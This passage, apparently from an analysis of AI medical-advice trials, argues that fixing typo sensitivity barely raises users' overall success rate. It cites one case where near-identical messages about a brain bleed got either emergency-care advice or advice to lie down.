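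These losses limit how much robustness to wording can help. Suppose users provide enough information 70% of the time, the model then answers correctly 90% of the time, and users accept a correct answer half the time. If success requires all three, users end up with the right answer in 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 31.5% of cases. If typos lower the model's accuracy by five percentage points, eliminating their effect would raise its accuracy to 95% but users' success rate to only 33.3%.

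Wording may still matter a lot in individual cases. Two participants in the trial sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. One pair of messages isn't enough to tell whether the wording or chance made the difference, but researchers could find out by sending each message many times. They could also send every message in such a trial many times, both as written and with its errors corrected, and compare any drop in performance caused by the errors with the drop on a perturbed benchmark.
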